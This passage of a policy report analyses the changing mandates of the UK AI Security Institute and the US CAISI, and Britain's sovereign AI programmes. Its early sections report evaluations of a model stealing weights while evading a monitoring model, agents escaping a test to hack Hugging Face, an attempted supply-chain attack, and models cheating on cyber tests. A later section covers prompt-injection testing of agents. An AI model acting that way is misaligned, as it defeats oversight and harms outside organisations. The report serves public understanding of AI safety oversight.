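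To assess the risk of loss of control, the institute starts with a feared outcome and breaks it down into the abilities an AI system would need to cause it. By May 2025 it had built 50 tasks to test whether a system could copy itself across the internet. In one task, a model has to steal another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without alerting a third model that is monitoring it. Testers use imitation websites and networks for such tasks so that a model that succeeds does no harm.

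In 2026, during what the institute describes as a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute disclosed the incident, and in October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other programs rely on). In another evaluation, run entirely in simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models. The institute also found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability.

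This incident is good evidence against a sharp division between security and safety. The testers set out to measure a skill that criminals might exploit, but the model's own conduct became the problem. An institute whose mandate covered only hostile use would have struggled to justify investigating its own accident.

### Loss of control enters security policy

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the hack on September 4, in a letter the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what developers had to report after such an incident and whether the government still thought their voluntary commitments were enough.

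Narayan announced a set of measures on October 12, detailed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Some were ordinary cyber defence. Two pilots had used advanced AI to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems, and the government would extend the programme. Other measures dealt with AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. The institute and the NCSC would work out how to respond to a major incident involving agents. Such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government would also look at ways to identify and report near misses.

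By late 2026, ministers had also said they would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it. The bill is a proposed law to protect services such as hospitals and utilities. Ministers named loss of control among the risks to cover, although in 2023 the government had treated that as an AI safety risk.

Most of these pledges committed the government only to considering action. It would "explore" changes to the law and settle the details later with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. Narayan was blunter with developers, telling them not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he announced no penalty for doing so. In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Woollacott (2026) quotes a description of advanced AI as "a question of national security, also a question of democratic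 power" and asks whether the pledges go far enough.

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent their own warning to Prime Minister Burnham on November 29. He read parts of their letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question prime ministers. The directors wrote that developers had begun using AI to help make new models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up progress. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

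They concluded that if development continues as it is, the abilities of AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and the resulting harm could be serious. They said they remained highly uncertain about this as well. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which they wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They saw "no reliable evidence" that those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

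Burnham went a little further than the passages he read out, telling the committee that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes those words to the letter, but in the transcript they come after the quotation ends. He also said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November alone than in the previous six months combined, the figure that alarmed people most. That increase concerns hostile use, but the directors' conclusion is about oversight and control and would hold even if no criminal used a model.

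The government gave the institute new work in response. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked companies to let it evaluate their models independently. His main international goal on AI is for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Less than two years before he proposed it, another Labour minister had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name.

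### Which criticisms the record supports

The institute has so far not ignored malfunctions, as critics feared it would. The Center for AI Policy had read the new remit as covering only harms with a perpetrator, but loss of control became the institute's most frequent subject and then the main theme of its advice to the Prime Minister. The critics still have a point about the wording, because Kyle listed criminal and military dangers but included only a general sentence or two about risks from the models themselves. The research on loss of control has depended on how the institute's leaders and later ministers chose to interpret his words, and a stricter reading of "security" would not require a new document.

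Khlaaf of AI Now feared that the partnership with the defence laboratory would lead to superficial tests, a concern that is harder to judge. None of the institute's 72 post summaries describes an assessment of a model for military use, but the institute probably wouldn't publish one. It has hardly been lenient in its public work. It has reported cheating by the models it tests and dangerous behaviour by models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of its close partners, and it disclosed a serious failure in its own testing. This public work doesn't show how rigorously it tests a system that the Ministry of Defence wants to buy.

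Critics were partly right about wider social effects. The speaker in UKAuthority worried about inequality, jobs and the environment. In February 2026 the institute published a pilot study, done alongside the government's Future of Work Unit, on how much AI raises workers' productivity. It has also analysed 177,000 of the tools that AI agents work with to examine how people use those agents. No post since the renaming is mainly about inequality or the environment.

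The critics were right about bias. The institute published nothing mainly about it in the 20 months after the renaming, and ministers did not raise it again in the announcements of October and November 2026. The programmes Kyle referred the subject to may do useful work on products and the organisations that adopt them. But nobody at the institute now has the job of repeating the career experiment on new models to check whether they still steer the children of poorer parents away from the diplomatic service.

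## The case for adding national competitiveness

The United States also narrowed its institute's list of risks in 2025, but it gave the institute a new purpose too. That June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would keep testing models and help American AI succeed against foreign rivals.

In the US Department of Commerce's statement, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure. The mandate he issued does not contain the word "safe", although he had used it a week earlier, when he sounded milder. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him telling an awards ceremony that people want somewhere to ask "Is this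 a safe model?" and that the government was not going to regulate the answer.

### The six clauses

An opening line makes CAISI industry's main contact in government, and six clauses set out its tasks. The table sorts them by aim.

| Clause | Task | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and standards | Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems; help industry develop voluntary standards | Security and competitiveness |
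| Agreements and tests | Make voluntary agreements with developers; lead unclassified tests for risks to national security | Security |
| International race | Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of competition | Mainly competitiveness |
| Adversaries' systems | Look for vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign foreign influence | Security |
| Coordination | Develop methods and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Security |
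| Representation abroad | Guard against burdensome foreign regulation; ensure US dominance of international standards | Competitiveness |

No clause in Lutnick's mandate for CAISI is only about safety. The clause on agreements and tests comes closest, because it keeps most of US AISI's work. Its examples of "demonstrable risks" are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, three of the four dangers in Biden's memorandum of October 2024. Lutnick left out the fourth, "system autonomy". Because he introduced the examples with "such as", CAISI may still test for loss of control, but nothing requires it to.

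Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". He probably meant to exclude dangers he thought speculative, and in mid-2025 many people would have counted loss of control among them. Excluding loss of control has been much harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company.

The clause on the international race covers both security and market questions. Comparing American and Chinese systems has a security use, because a government that fears a rival's cyberweapons needs to know how good the rival's models are. The number of customers a foreign model has is mostly a market question. Lutnick also told CAISI to work regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, which could use both kinds of information.

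CAISI's mandate to search for backdoors covers only adversaries' systems. CAISI could still look for hidden flaws in an American model under the mandate's clause on guidelines, and the Commerce Department mentioned threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad". Even so, the mandate treats foreign models as possible threats and American ones mainly as assets to secure.

### Tasks added by the AI Action Plan

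President Trump's AI Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025. That December, NIST counted "seventeen taskings" for CAISI in the plan in a recruitment notice, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The plan's text in the AI policy database AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), does contain seventeen recommended actions that name CAISI, though one appears twice verbatim.

Most of the seventeen concern security. CAISI is to lead tests of whether advanced models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, and to help developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal staff. It is also to help write standards for heavily guarded data centres and set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can exchange warnings about AI threats. It also evaluates Chinese models, including for Communist Party talking points. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025)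 was "particularly excited" about the national security tests.

A few actions restore part of the safety aim. CAISI is to work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding how models work internally, making them resistant to attack, and AI control, which the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) describes as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control". It is also to help emergency teams prepare for AI systems that fail. The stated reason for the control research is that commanders cannot rely on a system in battle if nobody can predict what it will do. Loss of control had dropped out of the American mandate in June but returned within two months, this time as an obstacle to using AI.

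The plan names CAISI for very little of the commercial work. The Commerce Department as a whole is responsible for the export programme, and the State and Commerce Departments are to argue against "burdensome regulations" in international bodies. NIST is to speed up the adoption of AI in fields such as healthcare and farming, but the plan does not mention CAISI in connection with this work.

### How adoption moved to the top

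CAISI began working on AI adoption anyway. In the December notice, NIST sought people to measure how much AI raises productivity and to run field tests of which systems users prefer. The following March, it invited hospitals, banks and schools to discuss what was stopping them from using AI. It wanted the discussions to produce a list of CAISI evaluations that would "lower barriers".

CAISI also became an adviser to the government's own buyers. It signed an agreement on March 18, 2026 with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI models and choose between them. CAISI will help work out how to evaluate a model's performance, security and usefulness in an agency's real work, before and after the agency adopts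 it.

Testing AI models before agencies buy them serves more than one aim. Proper testing may protect the public from a bad model, whatever the agency's reason for doing it. NIST presents the agreement as a way for agencies to "confidently adopt AI at scale".

Nine days later NIST (2026) briefed its advisory committee with slides that list five "focus areas" for CAISI:

- support the adoption of AI throughout the American economy
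- shape the international environment in favour of American AI
- track strategic competition with China
- support the secure deployment of American AI
- protect American AI from adversaries

Three of the five items on the list are about competitiveness and two are about security. The first item is close to a new task, and no one had amended the mandate to add it. Lutnick's clauses cover the adoption of foreign systems but not of American ones, unless "harnessing" in the opening line counts.

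The list of five areas is a poor guide to how CAISI's staff spend their time, and better evidence of what its leaders thought their superiors wanted to hear about. It omits testing models for dangerous abilities, which later slides describe at length. That work includes a taskforce on national security testing, which CAISI chairs and whose members include the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy.

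### From AI to SI

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order that gave CAISI its present name. The order tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that agencies need not change documents they have already issued, and that the order gives the new term the old term's existing legal definition. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

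CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 12, when Reuters used the new name in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Trump's reason for the change, "It's not artificial, it's super," and reports that some other agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

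An institute's tasks can change unnoticed when its name changes, so the wording of the mandate is worth checking line by line. Three versions are public: Lutnick's statement of June 2025, a copy of CAISI's web page from March 20, 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, and NIST's page as of late November 2026. Apart from capitals and punctuation, they differ as follows.

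| Passage | Changes from June 2025 to March 2026 | Changes from March to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | None | "AI" becomes "SI" once |
| Guidelines and standards | "NIST Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST organizations" becomes "NIST staff" | "AI" becomes "SI" once |
| Agreements and tests | None | "AI" becomes "SI" twice |
| International race | None | "AI" becomes "SI" three times |
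| Adversaries' systems | None | "AI" becomes "SI" once |
| Coordination | None | None |
| Representation abroad | "NIST Information Technology Laboratory" becomes "NIST staff" | "AI" becomes "SI" once |

The autumn renaming replaced one abbreviation nine times and did not add, remove or reword any task. NIST had made the only other edit by March 2026, when it stopped naming the laboratory that CAISI should work with on standards. This leaves CAISI slightly freer to choose its partners.

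The body's title changed a little more than its mandate. "Standards and Innovation" became "Advancing Innovation and Standards", which puts innovation first, though whoever chose the words may only have wanted to keep the old abbreviation recognisable. The new term "superintelligence" can also mislead. Most AI developers use it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and a reader who takes it that way will think CAISSI deals only with future machines, when it deals with the same systems as before.

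Its work since the renaming does not suggest a turn towards promotion either. NIST lists two new CAISSI documents. One is a draft on evaluating "uplift", meaning how much better people perform a task with AI's help, and is open for comment until February 2027. The other covers preparing for incidents while training and evaluating models, a subject closer to safety than anything in the six clauses.

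### Why a testing body might help industry

The best argument for a competitiveness aim is that buyers hold back when they cannot judge what they are buying. According to Trump's plan, slow adoption, more than any shortage of good models, keeps the country from AI's full benefits, partly because people distrust the technology and there are no clear standards for managing its risks. A hospital considering an AI system, for example, has little way of knowing whether the seller's claims are true. On this view, if a neutral body publishes a reliable way to check those claims, the hospital can buy with less risk, and industry benefits without favouritism because the firms with the best products gain most.

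The plan doesn't estimate how much adoption would rise, and careful measurement can also give buyers a reason to wait. CAISI built an imitation office software suite with thousands of realistic files to test whether attackers could hijack AI agents by planting instructions in what the agents read. It also built a system that keeps refining such attacks until one works. It found that ordinary security benchmarks often overstate how secure models are. A bank that took this finding seriously might put off using agents for a year. The delay could still help adoption in the long run, since a few early disasters would deter many more customers.

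Supporters also argue that standards shape markets. The plan's introduction, reprinted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will write the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. The White House repeats the prediction on its site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, replacing "AI" with "SI". Once an international standard exists, foreign buyers and regulators can require products to meet it. Firms that already meet it avoid the redesign their competitors face, so a country benefits from writing the first draft.

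But according to that prediction, standards result from market size. A role for CAISI is justified only if good work on standards also helps to win markets, and the plan gives no example of this. The claim is still plausible, and CAISI can contribute because few other bodies can try out a test method on unreleased American models. Open talk of "dominance" may make the job harder, because international standards need the agreement of other countries, whose delegates can also read CAISI's mandate.

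Another argument for adding competitiveness is that CAISI needs companies to cooperate. It cannot force them to show it anything, so they must expect some benefit. Under its agreements with developers, CAISI gets access to models before and after release, and the developers waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break the safeguards. In return, the developers receive confidential results and help from government experts on cyberattacks and weapons. CAISI was also planning guidelines against distillation, the practice of training a rival model on a leading model's answers. By early June 2026, it had reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

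Those agreements show that companies will work with a body that helps them, but not that the help has to include promotion. US AISI had signed agreements with leading developers by autumn 2024 without any duty to fight foreign rules for them, and UK AISI has no such duty today but still gets access. The companies seem to value expert testing and protection from theft, which a pure security mandate would also provide.

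### Did the new mission save the institute?

Early in 2025 US AISI looked likely to close. Trump had revoked the executive order behind it, Republicans in Congress had accused it of censorship, and it was left out of the Paris AI summit in February. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead kept it and gave it work to do. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". For anyone who wants governments to test AI, an institute with some objectionable clauses in its mandate is better than no institute.

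Some evidence suggests that the institute's survival didn't depend on those clauses. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in late May 2025, days before Lutnick's announcement, that the administration was about to choose that name. An early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Officials were therefore ready to keep the institute, with "safety" still in its name, with far less rewriting. The House Science Committee had also approved a bill for a similar centre in 2024, before anyone added competitiveness to its purpose. Carson himself credited support from both parties, industry and the public.

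"Leadership" in the abandoned name suggests that every version the administration considered included some promise of national advantage. The administration has continued to combine promoting innovation with work on security. In June 2026, Trump opened an order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and then called for coordinated action on the security risks of advanced AI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House panel advanced a Republican's bill to put CAISI into law the same month. A pro-innovation mission probably made CAISI easier for the administration to defend. It is much less likely that CAISI had to take on a duty to resist foreign regulation to stay open.

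### Harms outside security

The six clauses do not cover people harmed by a faulty model, such as a loan applicant it wrongly refuses or a patient it gives dangerous advice. Trump's plan goes further, directing NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks.

The mandate excludes these harms because it covers only risks to national security, not because it requires risks to be "demonstrable". The British career experiment clearly demonstrated one of these harms. The administration also thinks political slant can be measured, since "measuring foreign political bias in models" is among the jobs NIST advertised in December 2025. Its defenders can consistently say that propaganda from a hostile state is a security matter and a biased American model is not, but they cannot then argue that bias is too vague for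 a technical body to test.

The better reply is that another part of NIST does this work. Its Information Technology Laboratory runs the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme, which helps organisations judge the good and bad effects of the systems they use. The laboratory also evaluates deepfake detection methods and planned to release a first set of tools and test data for forensic examiners in September 2026. This split lets CAISI concentrate on a few grave dangers.

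The weakness of the split is that the laboratory's staff, who study harm to the public, may not see a model until its release. In the March slides, CAISI holds the agreements that give the government access to unreleased models, while the laboratory's programme mainly helps other organisations check their own systems. CAISI's staff see models earlier but have instructions to look for something else. NIST could fix much of this by letting the laboratory's staff run their tests under CAISI's agreements.

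Regulators could also fill some of the gap. The plan calls for CAISI to help write guidelines for agencies that evaluate AI "for compliance with existing law", and it suggests that regulators use evaluations more over time. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, notes that CAISI's findings could eventually prompt new regulations. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a similar division of labour for Britain. No regulator has to act on the American plan's suggestion.

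### Speaking for American firms abroad

The instruction to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" is the most unusual part of CAISI's mandate for a scientific body. Critics can fairly call this lobbying. If CAISI found a serious flaw in an American model and a foreign government cited the finding to justify a new rule, CAISI would have to either argue against a rule based on its own evidence or decide that the rule is necessary and stay out of the dispute.

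CAISI has a duty to oppose a foreign rule only if the rule is both burdensome and unnecessary, and a body that knows how to test models is better placed than most diplomats to tell a useful requirement from a useless one. Foreign governments sometimes write rules that no test can check, and everyone benefits if someone competent points this out. But the mandate gives no standard for "unnecessary", so the judgment falls to officials who are also supposed to represent American interests.

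So far the clause has not driven foreign partners away. CAISI and UK AISI did joint work in 2026, more than a year after Lutnick wrote it, and the March slides list UK AISI among CAISI's partners. But Britain has its own reasons to stay close to Washington, and a government trying to enforce rules on American companies might be less trusting.

A testing body also probably does not need the job of campaigning against foreign regulation. The House Science Committee's summary of CAISI's tasks for a January 2026 hearing included American dominance of standards but left out foreign regulation, perhaps only for brevity. The State Department already argues for American positions in international bodies. The Commerce Department is setting up a separate office, which the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the "primary national gateway" for selling American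 AI abroad. Either could take over the campaign against foreign rules without depriving CAISI of anything it needs to test models.

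## The case for building sovereign capability

For about six months in 2023, a single British taskforce had to build up the country's sovereign AI capability (its own models, computing power, firms and skills), bring AI into public services and study the dangers of AI, before the government split the work.

Supporters of sovereign capability fear that if hospitals and power networks depend on models that foreign companies control, those companies or their governments could cut Britain off. A committee of MPs has warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*.

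### One taskforce with three jobs

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce on April 24, 2023, with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* set out plans to spend the money on infrastructure for these models and on buying AI for public services, which would create openings for British developers. Ministers expected the first public-service pilots within six months. The taskforce would also help direct about £900 million of planned spending on computing power.

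Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that "the greatest capability we can develop" was in safety and reliability, because people and businesses would adopt AI more confidently if they trusted it. This argument is mainly about growth, and it gives governments little reason to study dangers that customers don't know about.

The emphasis changed in June, when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research "a key focus" for the months before the Bletchley summit. Ministers still wanted the taskforce to build British capabilities in foundation models, but no longer mentioned the pilots.

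In September the government renamed the team. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". It reported on recruits, partners and computing power, but left out the pilots and British-made models. The taskforce still officially had all three jobs. According to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement made 12 days later, it would also "strengthen UK AI capability" and deliver uses of AI in the public sector. The summit probably explains much of the shift towards safety, since it gave the safety researchers a fixed date and an international audience.

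### What stayed in the department

When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on November 2, 2023, it kept the safety research and evaluations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) remained responsible for finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities.

The UK government barely explained the division. The only reason it gave in the founding paper was that the two jobs would remain in the department "as policy functions". Donelan told the House of Lords committee why the state needed an institute, but not why the institute should have only part of the taskforce's work. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported the division the next day, also without giving a reason.

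"Policy functions" suggests that ministers should choose which industries to support and where public services use AI, while testing a model is technical work. The government asked for evaluations free of the commercial pressure that developers face, but a body whose job was to grow British AI would soon have come under some commercial pressure too.

Another possible explanation is that the government simply followed an existing division between teams. The taskforce's researchers already worked alongside a separate team of civil servants, and the research team became the core of the institute.

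It is harder to tell what the money was for. In April the £100 million was for infrastructure and public-service procurement. In November the government cited the same £100 million as proof that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. It promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding for the institute every year for the rest of the decade, if the need continued, but set out no separate budget for the taskforce's two jobs that the institute did not take over.

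### The separate programmes

Sovereign capability became prominent again in British policy in January 2025 with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the Labour government's programme for economic growth through AI. The plan aimed to make Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with serious companies at several layers of the industry. A government unit called Sovereign AI now has £500 million to invest in British firms, with computing power as a priority. It backed a chip start-up in August 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, 2026). In November it invested in another chip firm, Fractile, alongside the state-owned British Business Bank (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026).

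The largest commitment came on June 8, 2026, when Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, published the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which commentators often call the sovereignty plan. The government says the plan involves "over £1.1 billion" of public and private investment. At about the same time, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a strategy on sovereign computing power for British start-ups, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026).

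| Item | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer, due in 2030 | £750 million | Computing power for researchers, start-ups and public services; includes £400 million for new kinds of chip |
| Venture fund led by Playground Global, a US investor | Up to £150 million | Invest in AI hardware companies based in Britain |
| Hardware innovation | £120 million | Help firms design, build and test new chips |
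| Skills | £80 million | Bursaries and doctoral training for engineers and chip designers |
| Hardware security research | £18 million | Make AI hardware harder to attack |

These sums come to about £1.12 billion, two-thirds of it for the supercomputer. The chip money includes a £150 million advance market commitment. Before the chips are sold commercially, the government agrees a technical specification and promises to buy chips that meet it, so a start-up can show investors a likely customer.

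Kendall wrote that Britain wanted "strategic leverage" in the parts of global supply chains that matter most, and would not "replicate every part" of them. The hope is that other countries will need something from Britain when Britain needs something from them.

The forecasts are much more ambitious. In *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the UK government's press release for the plan, ministers note that 5% of a trillion-dollar chip market would bring in $50 billion, or about £36 billion at the exchange rate implied elsewhere in the release. The whole British semiconductor industry will earn about £14 billion in 2030, or £17 billion if growth is high, according to a study the government published the same day.

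The plan also leaves a large gap, because none of the items in the table pays for training a British rival to the leading American models. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that a business can host its systems at home and keep the freedom to switch suppliers, but still has a "strategic dependency" if the most capable models belong to foreign companies. Tristan Shortland of the IT company Infinity Group pointed out that "sovereignty doesn't automatically create capability". Both work for firms that sell technology or advice, but neither remark does much to promote what those firms sell.

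UK AISI has no stated role in the plan's announcement, but the two are connected through shared computers. The new supercomputer will join the AI Research Resource, the public computing programme to which ministers promised the institute priority access in 2023. The government is also doubling the computing power available there to firms that Sovereign AI backs. If the machines are full, somebody will have to decide whether a safety test or a start-up goes first. The 2023 promise favours the safety test, but ministers made it before Sovereign AI was backing any firms.

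Andy Burnham continued the push for sovereign capability when he became prime minister in July 2026. Narayan, the AI minister, made building AI chips in Britain central to plans to revive industry, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026). Burnham also broke up DSIT. Ball (2026) writes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham scattered technology policy across government and that experts disagreed about the result.

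For AI, the effect was partly the opposite. The UK government moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. It also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to look for growth and better public services. Much of what the 2023 taskforce did is therefore back in one department, although the institute remains a separate team. Support for new industries went mainly to the business department.

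### Reasons to give one body both jobs

AI experts are scarce. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce had researchers with a combined 50 years of experience, and Hogarth (2023) reported 150 years by the end of October. A government that starts with so little expertise would struggle to staff two teams that compete for the same people, when someone who can find the weaknesses in a model can also advise a minister on which models to buy.

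Britain has shared experts in this way. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan credits her with building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas for new data centres. The 2023 taskforce also helped set up Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that now serves researchers of every kind. But Leung did both jobs while the institute and the industrial programmes had separate mandates, so her career is better evidence for sharing people than for merging the bodies.

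Supporters of a joint body also want to build safety in from the start. A tester who first sees a model shortly before release can report flaws but is unlikely to get it redesigned, while a body that commissions a system can set conditions before work begins. For this reason, ministers in 2023 wanted British capability to have "safety and reliability at its core".

Chips are a good example. CHERI, a technology developed in Britain, builds protection into the processor and can remove whole classes of security flaws, including common errors in how programs use memory. UK AISI's cyber testers could probably tell chip designers which protections are becoming urgent. The same reasoning barely applies to models, because the most advanced ones used in Britain come from foreign companies that no British body commissions.

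A joint body might also bargain better. The White House briefly interrupted UK AISI's voluntary access to new models in September 2026. A body with contracts to award could make access a condition of doing business with the British state. The original taskforce would have had a budget for such contracts.

The early history counts against this. AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models by June 2023, less than two months after ministers announced it and before it could have bought much. Buying power might help keep access that a company is tempted to withdraw. It would help less if the company's own government asked for the withdrawal, and leverage from British chips will take years to build, if it comes at all.

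Building models also gives people practical knowledge. An engineer who has trained a large model knows where training tends to go wrong and what a developer might leave out of a report. The taskforce set out to give its researchers the same resources they would have at a leading company, including computing power to train existing models further and study their inner workings. But it got much of its practical knowledge by hiring people from companies and research groups such as DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI still attracts very good technical staff, although it pays less than the private sector. As long as it can hire them, Britain can learn from people who built models elsewhere.

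### Reasons to keep two

Ministers modelled the 2023 taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Covid vaccines for Britain. They admired its speed and its freedom to make decisions but paid less attention to what it left to others. The Vaccine Taskforce bought vaccines and supported manufacturers. Few people would have wanted it to judge the safety of the vaccines it was buying as well, and a separate regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, decided whether each one was safe enough to use.

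Hogarth's taskforce argued that a "neutral third party" had to develop evaluations, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". A state body with shares in AI companies would have a similar conflict of interest. Before starting work, Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. A body that ran the Sovereign AI fund could not do the same, because its job would include holding such shares.

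One aim can also crowd out the other. In 2023 the taskforce concentrated on safety, and within five months it published a progress report that didn't cover two of its three jobs. Funding would now favour capability instead. UK AISI has £66 million a year, against £1.1 billion for the hardware plan and £500 million for the Sovereign AI fund, though the larger sums cover several years. Even so, the head of a combined body would probably spend most of their time on chips, investors and a supercomputer.

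Building national capability also takes longer than testing models. A new chip can take years to develop, and the supercomputer is not due until 2030. UK AISI may have only a short time to test a model before the developer releases it, and can't delay the tests until a procurement round ends.

A drawback of separating UK AISI from Sovereign AI is that neither the founding paper nor the 2026 announcement requires anyone to bring UK AISI's findings to the people who choose what Sovereign AI funds. A written agreement could solve most of this problem by having UK AISI advise on the security of the technology while giving Sovereign AI no say over what UK AISI publishes. This would keep most of the benefit of shared expertise without a shared mandate. The agreement would not settle who decides when the two disagree, and Narayan currently speaks for both.

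### A British industry of testers

In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed a middle position. They want UK AISI to help Britain build a domestic AI assurance industry, which would test AI systems and verify their makers' claims. They also think the institute needs useful work besides pre-deployment testing, now that it can no longer count on privileged access to new models.

Britain already has part of this industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the organisations that grew up around the institute and the Bletchley summit, such as Apollo Research and Faculty AI, with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the economy. They also cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. Even if the two figures measure different things, that would be extraordinary growth in about four years, and the proposal is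 easier to defend without the 2030 figure.

UK AISI would help partly by continuing to develop Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use. If Inspect became the industry standard, new testing firms would not have to write their own tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect British firms to gain the most, because they could hire people trained on Inspect and work with the team that improves it. But the software is open source, so foreign rivals would not have to write their own tools either, and any British advantage would come from people, who can move abroad.

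The institute would also help create customers for domestic testing firms. Some uses of AI, especially in critical national infrastructure, may need what Cavanaugh and Camilleri call "sovereign assurance", meaning tests by domestic firms that meet a high standard. UK AISI would help write the requirements. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing bodies, would decide which firms met them, and government departments could then buy from a list of approved suppliers. Certification might also help those firms win private contracts.

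This division of labour is the best part of the proposal. UK AISI would set a standard without choosing which firms succeed, and it would gain no stake in whether any particular model passes. But it would have some stake in the testers' reputation. If a certified British firm missed a serious flaw in a model, UK AISI might have to report a failure under requirements it had helped to write.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that UK AISI should not lead the introduction of AI into public services, because doing so would overstretch its technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset. That was one of the jobs the government left in DSIT in 2023, and the Cabinet Office now does it alongside UK AISI. They also warn the institute against becoming a research funder, although it already gives out grants.

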